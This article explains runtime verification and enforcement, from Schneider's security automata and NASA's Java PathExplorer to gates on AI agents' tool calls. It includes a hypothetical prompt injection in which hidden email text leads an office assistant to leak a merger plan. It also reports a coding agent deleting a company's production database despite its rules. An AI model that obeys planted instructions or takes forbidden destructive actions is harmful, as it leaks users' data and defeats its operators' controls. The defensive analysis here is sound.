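# Runtime enforcement of safety policies on programs and AI agents

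## Detecting a violation and blocking it

Runtime enforcement means watching a program while it runs and stepping in before it breaks a rule. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary software, where a rule might bar one user's program from accessing another user's files. Engineers now build the same kind of check around AI agents. A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose the next step and carry it out through outside functions, such as sending an email or querying a database. Each request to run a function, called a tool call, contains the tool's name and its arguments, which for an email are the recipient, subject and text.

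Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. By their account, it only detects violations, and the program typically carries on unchanged. NASA's Java PathExplorer, an early tool for Java programs, worked this way. Enforcement also changes the run so that the rule holds. Falcone (2010), in *You Should Better Enforce than Verify*, advocated it as an extension of verification. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, warn newcomers that researchers disagree about terminology, even about how "monitoring" differs from "verification".

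### An office assistant with one rule

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can read files and messages and send email. The company sets one policy, which is that the assistant may not send email outside the company after reading a confidential file. This policy adapts a stricter example from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), about code that arrives over a network and might leak what it reads. Schneider's policy barred the code from sending any message after it had read any file.

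An employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about prices and then send a colleague a summary of a merger plan. The supplier's message contains a line of hidden text instructing any AI system that reads it to forward any plans it finds to two outside addresses. This is a prompt injection, text that makes an agent follow instructions its user did not give, and in this run it succeeds.

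| | Event | Confidential file read before this event? | Within the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the supplier's message | No | Yes |
| 2 | Email the public price list to the supplier | No | Yes |
| 3 | Read the merger plan, marked confidential | No | Yes |
| 4 | Email a summary to the colleague | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Email the plan to an outside address | Yes | No |
| 6 | Email the plan to a second outside address | Yes | No |

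Each row is an event, one observed step of the run. The trace is the sequence of events so far, and a policy is a rule that defines which traces are acceptable. A monitor reads the trace and checks it against the policy.

Events 2 and 5 are both emails to an outsider with a document attached. They differ only in what happened before them, so a monitor that looks at each call in isolation cannot apply this policy. The monitor must also remember whether a confidential file has been read. Schneider draws his monitor as an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". In an office version of this automaton, the first state permits every action, and reading a confidential file moves the automaton into the second state, which has no transition for an outside email. If such an email occurs in the second state, the automaton rejects the trace.

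The monitor also depends on what its events contain. Bartocci and colleagues point out that the choice of events determines which properties anyone can describe. If the assistant's software reported only the names of the tools, the trace would be "read, send, read, send, send, send", and events 4 and 5 would look the same. The events have to include the file's label and the recipient's address.

The office policy is a safety property because every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it, as with event 5. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that every customer's question eventually gets an answer. No finite trace can show that the assistant has broken this rule, because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. Schneider gives the example of access to a shared resource, where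 "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property but "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is. The distinction matters because Schneider proved that a monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties.

After event 4, a monitor cannot yet conclude that the run has satisfied the policy, because the next call may break it. Leucker and Schallhart therefore want monitors to have at least three verdicts. A monitor should report "false" only if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the policy, "true" only if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the office assistant, the verdict is inconclusive up to event 4 and false from event 5 on, and it never becomes true while the assistant can still send email.

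### The same run under a log, an alarm and a gate

The simplest arrangement is to keep a log and check it afterwards. The software writes all six events to a file, and a monitor reads the file that night. Bartocci and colleagues note that offline checking interferes less with the running system and lets the monitor go back and forth over a complete trace. The monitor will easily find the violation at event 5, and the company will learn what leaked and to whom, but by then two strangers will have the merger plan.

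A live monitor reads events as they arrive and raises an alarm at event 5, after the first copy of the plan has gone. Whether the second copy follows depends on who receives the alarm and how fast they can stop an assistant that may issue its next call within a second. It also depends on whether the program waits for the monitor. In an asynchronous setup the program does not wait, so the alarm may come late. In a synchronous setup the program pauses after every event until the monitor has processed it, so a monitor that can halt the program could prevent event 6. It still could not stop the first copy if event 5 reports an email that has already been sent.

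To prevent a violation, the check has to happen between the request and its effect. A gate is a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose data through their tool calls, places its monitor after the model has produced the arguments and before the tool runs. It also records separately what the model generated, what the monitor passed on, what the tool executed and what the recipient received. An evaluator can then distinguish attempted leaks from actual ones, which a plain count of violations would combine.

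*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the gate's work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. In the office run, the state *s* records whether the assistant has read a confidential file and whether an outside email has followed. Before event 5, the state is (yes, no). When the assistant proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would result, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), which here is (yes, yes). The policy Π assigns Allow or Block to every state, and Π(yes, yes) = Block. The monitor therefore refuses the call, keeps (yes, no) as the current state and sends the assistant an explanation it can use to try to recover. The monitor blocks event 6 in the same way.

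The gate stops both copies of the plan from leaving the company. But the plan and the planted instruction are still in the model's context, and the assistant may try to send the plan out another way. The policy will also block every later outside email in this run, including one that books a table for lunch. The user may think that block is a mistake, but it is correct because the email violates the policy as written.

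A gate can also make two kinds of error: a miss, where it allows a violating action, and a false block, where it stops a compliant one. The two standard guarantees in the theory, soundness and transparency, rule these out. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) defines an enforcer as sound if it always enforces the policy. An enforcer is transparent if it intervenes only when necessary and leaves a well-behaved run unchanged. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by blocking every action.

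### When nobody can undo the action

If event 5 had been an edit to a shared document with a version history, the alarm would have worked almost as well as the gate, because somebody would have restored the old version. Cassar uses the term runtime adaptation for a family of monitors built for such cases, which may let a violation happen and then act to limit its effects. This approach spares the program from waiting for permission at every step and is sensible when the damage can be repaired, but an email to a stranger can't be undone.

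On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a single call to the cloud provider Railway deleted the database and its backups together, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which reports that the whole episode took nine seconds. PocketOS eventually recovered from a three-month-old backup, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

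A person can't react to an alarm fast enough to stop a single call, and a log would only have recorded when the data was lost. The agent did have written rules, and in its reply to Crane it quoted one, in capitals, against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. But a rule in an agent's instructions is just text that the model reads and may or may not follow. Nothing checked the agent's call to the provider's delete function before it ran. A gate that held every deletion of production data until a person approved it could have stopped the call, provided somebody had thought to write that policy.

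### What a gate has to be

The classical answer to what makes such a check trustworthy dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the findings of an expert panel on the problem. At their center is the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

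- It must be tamper proof, since anyone who can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, sharpens the last of these: small enough means capable of proof.

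The report uses a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, as a cautionary example. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a kind of reference monitor. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large, and attackers hired to test it had already broken in several times.

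Much the same applies to the office assistant. A gate on its email tool is no use if the assistant can also send calendar invitations, upload files or type commands into a terminal. An incomplete check can defeat a correct policy, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a real office assistant, early in 2026. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential although customers had policies in place to prevent that. In an advisory quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a code error that let through items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected.

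Tampering also takes a different form when the guarded program is a language model, because the model writes the arguments that the gate inspects. If the model could label an outside address "internal", it could bypass the policy. *The Claws in Plain Sight* therefore takes destinations and permissions from trusted records that the model cannot write to.

*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent policies and a gate that enforces them, comes closest to Anderson's demand for proof. Its core functions have proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. *Agenra* acknowledges that the proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies, the link to the tools, the Lean compiler itself or the assumption that every relevant send passes through the gate. All of these must be trusted. The proofs also do not cover the facts that the gate relies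 on. If an attacker has corrupted the company's address directory, the gate will follow its lookup rule correctly and approve the wrong recipient. The gate also cannot enforce a rule that the policy's author forgot to include.

### Why not settle the matter in advance?

A gate slows every call and needs upkeep, so it would be better to know beforehand that the assistant never breaks the rule. People usually try to establish this by testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Anderson harshly criticized relying on testing for security. Hired attackers who get in have found a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security remains unknown.

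Theorem proving and model checking aim to prove that a program is correct. Theorem proving does this much as a mathematician would, while model checking automatically examines every possible execution of a model of the system. The number of states to check tends to explode as systems grow. Leucker and Schallhart add that the result often applies to the model, and the real program may differ slightly from it.

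Runtime checking only has to decide whether the one trace the monitor observes is acceptable, which is easier than deciding whether all traces are. For rules and systems written as finite automata, checking one trace needs very little memory, while checking all of them belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be far harder. However, the result covers only the current run, and a monitor finds a fault only when the fault occurs. This is tolerable if the monitor can block the action, but much less so if it can only log it.

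Leucker and Schallhart recommend runtime checks when part of a system is a black box, when nobody has a precise description of its environment, or when its behavior depends on that environment. Language-model agents, which appeared years later, fit this description closely. A typical agent's code is a short loop that sends the conversation to the model, runs the tool call that comes back, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. Reading the loop doesn't reveal what the agent will do next, because the loop allows any sequence of calls that the tools permit. The next call depends on a model with billions of parameters and on text that strangers may have written.

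Some outsiders who send messages to AI agents are hostile. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a planted instruction can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own. No test suite covers every message an outsider might send, but a gate can block a harmful call without anyone having predicted the message or the model's response, provided it has the proposed call, the trace so far and a policy that fits the case.

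Commercial platforms have begun to work this way. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls actually check, reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses fixed rules to decide on every tool call, and that its Foundry service checks both the call and the tool's response. Researchers have built their own gates, including AgentSpec, Progent, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that each of these was released with its own benchmark, so a good score for one is little evidence of how it would compare with the others.

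## Monitoring Java programs: Java PathExplorer and its successors

Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu began publishing on Java PathExplorer, or JPaX, at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2001. In *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* (2001), they explained that future spacecraft would make decisions without waiting for instructions from the ground, and that their software would become more complex and more likely to cause a mission to fail. The Ames group had already built two model checkers for Java, which could handle programs with a few million states but failed on large ones. Testing worked on programs of any size, but it was ad hoc, and somebody usually had to judge each run by hand. With JPaX, an engineer wrote the program's requirements in a formal language and ran the program, and the tool automatically checked the run against them.

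### Getting events out of a program

A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, the instructions that a Java virtual machine executes. Java PathExplorer (JPaX) instruments the bytecode, which means it inserts extra instructions that send out an event whenever the program reaches them. Because JPaX works on the compiled files, nobody has to edit the source code.

Threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share the same memory. To keep threads from interfering with each other, programmers use locks, each of which only one thread can hold at a time. JPaX has six kinds of events: a thread reads a variable, writes a variable, takes a lock, releases a lock, starts another thread, or joins another thread (waits for it to finish).

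Reporting all of these all the time would be wasteful, so a script specifies which ones JPaX generates. According to *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002), a search for data races needs all six kinds, and a search for deadlocks needs all except reads and writes. Checking a written requirement needs only the writes to variables it depends on. The script also names conditions on those variables. For example, it might define "overheated" as a temperature variable above 90, and the requirement would then use only the name "overheated". Engineers can therefore write requirements before the program exists.

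The instrumented program sends its events as plain text to a file or through a socket, a communication channel between two running programs. The observer passes each event to whichever analyses the user has switched on. It can analyze a file after the run is over, or use a socket to analyze events while the program runs, even from a different computer. Only the instrumentation is specific to Java, so the same observer can check a C++ program that has been instrumented to emit events.

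This arrangement was slow at first. Havelund and Roşu reported in a 2001 conference paper that its two buffers, one between the program and the observer and one between the observer and the logic engine, sometimes slowed the program tenfold.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Ordinary propositional logic describes a single moment, for example "the light is green and not red". It can't express the requirement that a traffic light must turn yellow between green and red, because that concerns the order of moments. Temporal logic adds operators for this purpose. JPaX uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. It has four main operators about the future:

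- **next** *F*: *F* holds in the following state.
- **always** *F*, written □*F*: *F* holds now and in every later state.
- **eventually** *F*, written ◇*F*: *F* holds now or in some later state.
- *F* **until** *G*: *G* holds at some point, and *F* holds in every state before that.

The traffic light requirement becomes □(green → (¬red until yellow)), which means that whenever the light is green, it will not be red until it has been yellow.

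JPaX's simplest way to check such a formula is to rewrite it after each state into a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the first state is green, JPaX keeps the original formula, because it must always hold, and adds the obligation "¬red until yellow". If the light stays green, nothing changes. If it turns yellow, the obligation is met and JPaX removes it. If it turns red first, the obligation and therefore the whole formula become false, and JPaX prints a warning.

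The whole procedure takes eight equations in Maude, a language for describing systems by rewriting rules. Havelund and Roşu noticed no significant difference in practice between the Maude version and a colleague's 1,400-line Java program that used automata. They also wrote a generator that does the rewriting in advance. It applies every possible event to the formula, and to each formula that results, until no new ones appear, and then treats each formula as a state of a small machine. For the traffic light, the generator took about 0.2 seconds to build a machine with two states besides "violated". The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so they recommended this method for short formulas.

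### What to do when the run stops

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but every monitored run is finite. JPaX therefore treats the last state as if it repeated forever. Havelund and Roşu had considered making every proposition false at the end instead, but then a condition that had held throughout the run would count as violated just because the program stopped.

Repeating the last state forever works badly for "eventually", because the verdict depends on when monitoring stops. For example, the rule □(question → ◇answer) says that every customer's question eventually gets an answer. If a question arrives, an answer goes out, a second question arrives and monitoring then stops, JPaX repeats the state with the unanswered question forever and reports a violation. If monitoring had stopped one state earlier, JPaX would have found the rule satisfied.

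The results are stranger for other formulas, such as ◇(□on ∨ □¬on), which means that a lamp eventually stays on forever or stays off forever. A lamp that blinks forever violates this formula. But every finite trace satisfies it in JPaX, because JPaX treats the last state as repeating forever, so the lamp never changes again.

In 2006, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Monitoring of real-time properties* replaced the forced yes or no with a semantics for finite traces that has three values: true, false and inconclusive. The office assistant's monitor used these same three verdicts. Under this semantics, the rule about customers' questions is inconclusive after every finite trace, so a monitor that reports only the verdict doesn't help an operator. The operator can add a deadline or keep statistics on how often questions have gone unanswered so far, as Havelund and Roşu suggested.

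Their experiments led them to doubt that future-time LTL was the right language for monitoring, and they preferred past-time LTL, which describes earlier events in the execution.

### One bit of memory for the past

Past-time LTL replaces "next" with "previously", "eventually" with "at some time in the past" and "until" with "since". A formula about the past is always either true or false at the current state, because everything it refers to has already happened. Safety requirements are usually easy to write in this form. The office policy is one example, because it depends only on what happened before an outside email.

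Havelund and Roşu also adopted an interval operator inspired by a monitoring system called MaC. In their web server example, START means that the server has just rebooted and DOWN means that it is down. The property [START, DOWN) holds when the server was rebooted recently and has not been down since.

It looks as though a monitor would have to search back through the trace for the last reboot and then check every state after it. In fact it needs only the previous answer. Let *v* be the truth value of the property in the current state. Then

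*v* = not DOWN and (START or previous *v*)

The server must be up now, and either it has just rebooted or the property already held one state ago. Before the first state, previous *v* counts as false. Here is a run of five states:

| State | What happens | START | DOWN | Previous *v* | New *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring begins with the server up | No | No | False | False |
| 2 | The server reboots | Yes | No | False | True |
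| 3 | Normal service | No | No | True | True |
| 4 | The server goes down | No | Yes | True | False |
| 5 | It is up again, with no reboot recorded | No | No | False | False |

The monitor receives the same input in states 3 and 5, since neither START nor DOWN is true in either. Its answers differ because the stored bit differs, and that bit holds everything relevant from earlier states. The monitor can therefore evaluate state 3 even if it has discarded the reboot event from state 2.

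The operator also has a weak version, which is also true when the server has never been down, even if no reboot was observed. It would be true in state 1 and have the same value as the strong version in every later state.

Longer formulas work the same way. At each state, the general algorithm computes the truth values of the formula's subformulas from smallest to largest, using the values stored for the previous state. It keeps only the values for the current and previous states, overwriting older ones. For a trace of *n* events and a formula of size *m*, the running time is proportional to *n* × *m*, and the memory is 2(*m* + 1) bits regardless of the trace's length.

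Even that is more than necessary, since only the temporal operators refer to the previous state. Havelund and Roşu give an example formula with nine subformulas but only three temporal operators, so three stored bits are enough. They suggest that the bits could be kept in processor registers, or that engineers could build such monitors in hardware to enforce safety requirements on physical devices. The office policy needs a single bit, "confidential file read", whose two values correspond to the two states of Schneider's automaton.

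### Finding errors that did not happen

JPaX's other two analyses need no written requirement. They check for data races and deadlocks, threading errors that ordinary tests often miss because the errors cause failures only under certain timings. Both analyses examine one run for signs of errors that could occur in another.

A data race occurs when two threads can access the same variable at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. Havelund and Roşu's example has two objects, *v1* and *v2*, each containing a number. One thread adds the number in *v2* to the number in *v1*, and another thread does the reverse. Each thread locks the object it is changing but reads the other object without locking it.

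JPaX searches for races with an algorithm called Eraser, which records the locks that each thread holds. For each shared variable, Eraser keeps the set of locks that were held during every access so far. The first thread reads the number in *v2* while holding only the lock on *v1*, and the second thread changes that number while holding only the lock on *v2*. The two accesses have no lock in common, so JPaX warns of a possible race, even if the threads did not access the variable at nearly the same time during the run.

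An obvious fix is to make each thread lock the other object before reading it. This removes the race but makes deadlock possible. The first thread locks *v1* and then tries to lock *v2*, while the second locks *v2* and then tries to lock *v1*. If each gets its first lock before the other gets its second, both wait forever.

JPaX finds such cases by building a graph of the locks. Whenever a thread that holds one lock takes another, JPaX adds an arrow from the first to the second. A cycle in the graph means that threads take locks in conflicting orders. The graph of the repaired program has an arrow from *v1* to *v2* and another from *v2* to *v1*, so JPaX gives a warning on every run, including those that finish normally.

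JPaX misses faults in code that the observed run never reaches, and some of its warnings describe deadlocks that no run could produce. For example, two threads that take a pair of locks in opposite orders cannot deadlock on them if both always take the same third lock first. JPaX's improved algorithm recognizes this false alarm, as well as those from cycles created by a single thread and cycles between pieces of code that can never run at the same time.

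The JPaX team got its main practical result by applying the deadlock analysis to the C++ software that controlled a rover, working with Rich Washington of the Ames robotics group. The analysis found a possible deadlock that testing had missed. The 2002 overview gives the software's size as 35,000 lines, while the team's 2001 papers give 90,000. The overview calls the finding "a deadlock", but *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* more carefully calls it a deadlock potential, meaning that the analysis had found locks taken in an order that could cause a deadlock. The result on real software is encouraging, but one case is not enough to estimate how many faults the tool would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

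Roşu later worked on the false alarms. *Runtime Verification at Work*, by Daian, Guth and colleagues, presents RV-Predict, a race detector that reports a race only if the recorded trace proves that it could occur. In a few runs of the test suite for Tomcat, a widely used Java application server, it found almost 40 distinct races, all of which Tomcat's developers fixed in the next release. With RV-Predict, the tests took 260 minutes instead of 50, which is acceptable for a test suite but hardly for a program in service.

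### Why JPaX could not block anything

JPaX only displayed a list of warnings, which could be empty. In 2001 its creators called influencing the program's behavior after a violation "at least equally interesting" but left it for future research. They had already ruled out algorithms that read a trace backwards, partly because such algorithms could never guide a program while it was running.

The obstacle was that the program sent events to the observer through a socket and continued without waiting for a verdict. Suppose that a rover must never start its drill while its wheels are moving. The inserted instruction sends a message that the variable "drill on" has been written, and the program continues. By the time the observer, perhaps on another machine, reads the message, the drill is turning. Even an instant verdict would make no difference, because the channel carries nothing back to the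 program.

An observer connected by a socket could still block a program's actions if the program waited for permission before each monitored step. Each of these steps would then be delayed by a round trip to the observer, and if the connection were lost, the program would either hang or continue without enforcement.

### Writing the check into the program

Insup Lee and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania developed MaC (monitoring and checking), which also began as a system that only raised alarms. A 2002 extension added steering, in which the checker responds to a violation by triggering an action that engineers have prepared in advance to return the program to a safe state. In a demonstration on a control system that keeps an inverted pendulum upright, MaC detected a faulty controller and reconfigured the system. Steering suits problems like this one because a pendulum takes a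 moment to fall. Steering would come too late for an action that does all its damage at once.

The alternative is to put the check inside the program, so that no message has to be sent. *Specification and Error Pattern Based Program Monitoring*, by Havelund, Johnson and Roşu, describes a variant of JPaX that does this. Programmers write a temporal formula as a comment in the source code, at the place where it should hold. A tool expands the comment into ordinary Java statements that update the stored state and throw an exception if the formula is false. The exception interrupts the program's normal flow, so this variant can stop what would come next.

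Whether the generated code stops the program depends on how it handles the exception and where the comment is placed. In the first traffic light example, the code catches its own exception immediately, prints the message, and lets the program continue. A check placed after the light has turned red can stop the next step, but it cannot prevent the light from turning red.

Security researchers developed the same idea into the inlined reference monitor, a term that Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider introduced around 2000. It places Anderson's reference monitor inside the program it guards. A tool inserts a check into the compiled code before every instruction that could matter to the policy. Each check updates a few stored bits that record events such as a file read, and halts the program if the next instruction would break the policy. The program cannot run ahead of the monitor, because both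 are part of the same sequence of instructions. The check can also inspect the program's variables directly.

The drawback is that the guard is now in the same memory as the program it is supposed to control. To meet Anderson's requirements, the rewriting tool must ensure that the program cannot overwrite the stored bits or jump past a check to the instruction it guards. A separate observer is easier to protect but, as with JPaX, it is harder to have it check an action before the program performs it.

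### Handlers that repair the fault

Halting is a crude response to a violation when the program is flying a spacecraft or serving customers. Java-MOP, which Roşu built with Feng Chen and Marcelo d'Amorim at the University of Illinois, lets programmers attach their own code to each rule, to run when the rule is violated. Chen, d'Amorim and Roşu (2005) call this code a violation handler in *Checking and Correcting Behaviors of Java Programs at Runtime with Java-MOP*. The handler can log the violation, throw an exception or try to repair the damage.

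Their main example is a program in which several clients take turns using a server. A client that can't get access adds itself to a waiting list and then suspends itself. When another client finishes, it takes the waiting client off the list and wakes it. If this happens after the waiting client has joined the list but before it has suspended itself, the wake-up call has no effect. The client then suspends itself, and because it is no longer on the list, no other client will wake it.

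The rule in Java-MOP is the pattern (suspend resume)*, so for each client these two calls must alternate, starting with suspend. In the faulty run, resume comes first. The monitor detects the violation, and its handler puts the client back on the waiting list, where the next client to finish will find it. The bug remains in the program but does no lasting harm in this run. Another example is a cruise control, whose handler brakes or accelerates when the car drifts five or more units from the chosen speed.

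Java-MOP monitors programs synchronously by default, and programmers have to request asynchronous monitoring. It can also generate the event for a method call just before the call happens, so a handler can prevent the call by throwing an exception.

The client program has a second bug that this rule can't catch. A client may join the waiting list so late that all the others have already finished, and it then sleeps until a new client arrives. This violates the requirement that every suspended client eventually resumes, which is a liveness property. Once that requirement has a deadline, the handler can wake the client when the deadline passes.

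Chen and colleagues also examined the programming interface for Java Card, a version of Java for smart cards. They identified around 40 critical properties beyond simple checks on individual calls, 30 of which concerned the history of calls. Monitors for such properties added relatively little overhead, since they watched few points in the program and usually just moved from one state to another. Chen and colleagues thought suitable handlers could very likely correct violations of these properties, but they did not report how many violations handlers repaired.

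RV-Monitor grew out of this framework and supports both Java and C. According to Daian and colleagues, it can also enforce a rule by delaying threads that try to act too early. They provide a database of more than 200 rules for using the standard Java and Android interfaces correctly, so programmers don't have to write the most common ones themselves.

### From variables to conversations

Havelund, who later moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, went on to work on rules about data. The one-bit method assumes a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions, such as START and DOWN. A rule like "nobody writes to a file that has been closed" needs a separate bit for each file, and the files aren't known in advance. First-order temporal logic can express such rules because it allows phrases like "for every file". DejaVu, which Havelund developed with Doron Peled and Dogan Ulus and presented in 2018,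 monitors these formulas by storing sets of values from the trace in binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent large sets. Unlike the one-bit method, it has no fixed limit on memory, which can grow with the number of different values in the trace.

The group has recently turned to language models. Havelund and his co-authors presented *The Power of Reframing*, on using these models to help construct monitors, at the 2025 runtime verification conference (researchr, *RV 2025*). The 2026 conference program includes two papers by Itay Cohen, Havelund, Moran Omer and Peled, *Monitoring LLM Conversations with First-Order Temporal Logic* and *DejaVuGuard* (RV 2026, *Runtime Verification 2026*, 2026). Research on rules for agents' tool calls also draws on this tradition, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) cites DejaVu.

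A conversation can serve as a trace, much like a run of a Java program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts and information, describes TemporalGuard, which translates each message into true-or-false propositions and checks past-time formulas over them. The survey rates runtime verification as the most immediately deployable of the methods it covers, but notes that plain past-time LTL has no operator for counting. The logic can easily express "an alarm goes off within *k* steps", but counting is needed for "no more than 5 percent of recent alarms were false".

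The translation into propositions is also less certain than it was for JPaX, which could read a variable to determine whether a server was down. Deciding whether a user's message shows that the user is in a crisis requires interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the trace will be wrong too, even though the monitor applies its formula correctly.

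## Which policies a monitor can enforce by blocking

Java PathExplorer only reported violations, so a late verdict was still useful. A monitor that blocks must decide before the next step takes effect, and for some policies the information it needs arrives too late or never. In 2000, Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead analyze the program's text, so they can draw conclusions about every run it might produce.

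### Schneider's argument

Schneider first defines a policy very broadly, as any test on the whole set of runs a program can produce. He then narrows this definition in three steps, each because of something a monitor lacks.

1. A monitor observes only one run. It can't compare this run with others that the program might have produced, so it needs a test *T* that applies to each run separately. A set of runs *S* then satisfies the policy exactly when *T*(σ) is true for every run σ in *S*.
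2. A monitor can't see the future. Suppose a company requires its assistant to file a copy of every customer email after sending it. Just after an email goes out, the trace breaks the rule, and filing the copy would repair it. But the assistant might crash in between, so a monitor can't let the trace get that far. If a finite trace τ fails the test, every continuation of τ must therefore fail it too.
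3. A monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many events. If a run σ fails the test, some finite beginning of σ must already fail it. The rule that every question eventually gets an answer does not meet this condition, because no finite trace can show a violation.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. John Rushby had argued informally in 1989 that security kernels, the small protected cores of some operating systems, can enforce safety but not liveness properties. Schneider's proof applies to monitored steps of any kind, from single memory accesses to calls between programs.

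### The security automaton

Schneider's security automaton is a machine that recognizes safety properties. It has a set of states, one or more of them initial, a set of input symbols (here the events), and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and passes it each step that the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program may go ahead. If it has none, the monitor stops the program. For the office policy, the transition function fits in a small table:

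| Current state | Read a confidential file | Email an outside address | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No transition | Stay |

In the office run, the automaton changes state when the assistant reads the merger plan. The new state has no transition for the first outside email with the plan, so Schneider's monitor ends the run there, and the assistant never attempts the second copy.

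The office gate refused the call and let the assistant continue. Schneider found that a monitor that can only refuse individual actions enforces somewhat fewer policies than one that can also stop the program, because under some policies a run can reach a point where no next step is acceptable.

### Access control, information flow and availability

Access control policies restrict which users may perform which operations on which objects. They are safety properties, because every violation ends with a user attempting an operation without the right to it. The automaton that enforces them needs more than one bit of memory. In Schneider's example, which uses a 1974 model by Butler Lampson, the state includes a set of triples (user, object, right), and a step may go ahead only if the triple it needs is in the set. The same automaton also checks steps that grant or remove rights, which only a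 user with a control right over the object may take.

Information flow policies restrict what people can infer from a system's behavior. A monitor can't tell from a run's trace whether the run violates such a policy, because that depends on what the system would have done in other runs. Suppose a supplier asks the office assistant whether the director is free on Thursday, and the assistant answers no. If it would have given the same answer whatever the merger plan contained, the supplier learns nothing about the plan. But if it would have answered yes had there been no merger talks, the answer leaks information about them.

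Schneider also points out that removing runs can break such a policy. For example, a program might have a secret bit *x* and a public bit *y*, with all four combinations occurring equally often. An observer who sees *y* learns nothing about *x*. If a monitor stops every run in which the two bits differ, *y* always equals *x* and reveals the secret. This can't happen with a safety property, because any subset of acceptable runs is still acceptable.

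Monitors that guard against leaks therefore enforce a stricter safety property instead of the real goal. The office policy, for example, blocks every outside email after a confidential file is read, whether or not the email reveals anything. Systems that label data and track the labels can block more selectively.

Another option is to change what the program can see. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider describe a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret. A program satisfies their policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No monitor can decide whether an arbitrary program does so, but a tool can rewrite programs before they run to omit the file from every directory listing. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

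Availability, if it means that nobody waits forever for a resource, fails at the third step, like the rule about answering questions. It becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time, a version that Virgil Gligor introduced in 1984.

A monitor can sometimes enforce part of a policy that it cannot enforce in full. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, no monitor can guarantee that a customer who has paid will receive the service, but a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything after the payment except delivering the service. The provider can still keep the money and stop working.

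### Combining and tightening policies

Two monitors that run side by side enforce both policies, because a step goes ahead only if both allow it. A company can therefore write one small automaton for outside email and another for deleting production data, check them separately, and place each one where its events occur. Policies joined by "or" can't be divided between separate monitors in this way. Suppose an outside email is acceptable if the assistant has read no confidential file or if a manager has approved the email. Two monitors that each checked one condition would block the email unless it met both, so a single monitor has to keep track of both facts.

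A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces every weaker policy that follows from it, because removing some of a system's possible runs never makes it violate a safety property. Schneider's original rule against sending any message after reading any file would have kept the merger plan inside the company, but it would also have blocked the summary that the employee asked the assistant to send to a colleague.

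### Safety properties that no monitor can check in time

Schneider's theorem establishes that every policy a monitor can enforce is a safety property. Some safety properties, however, are unenforceable. A few, such as the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, need unlimited memory. Schneider saw no reason to expect practical security policies to need that much memory.

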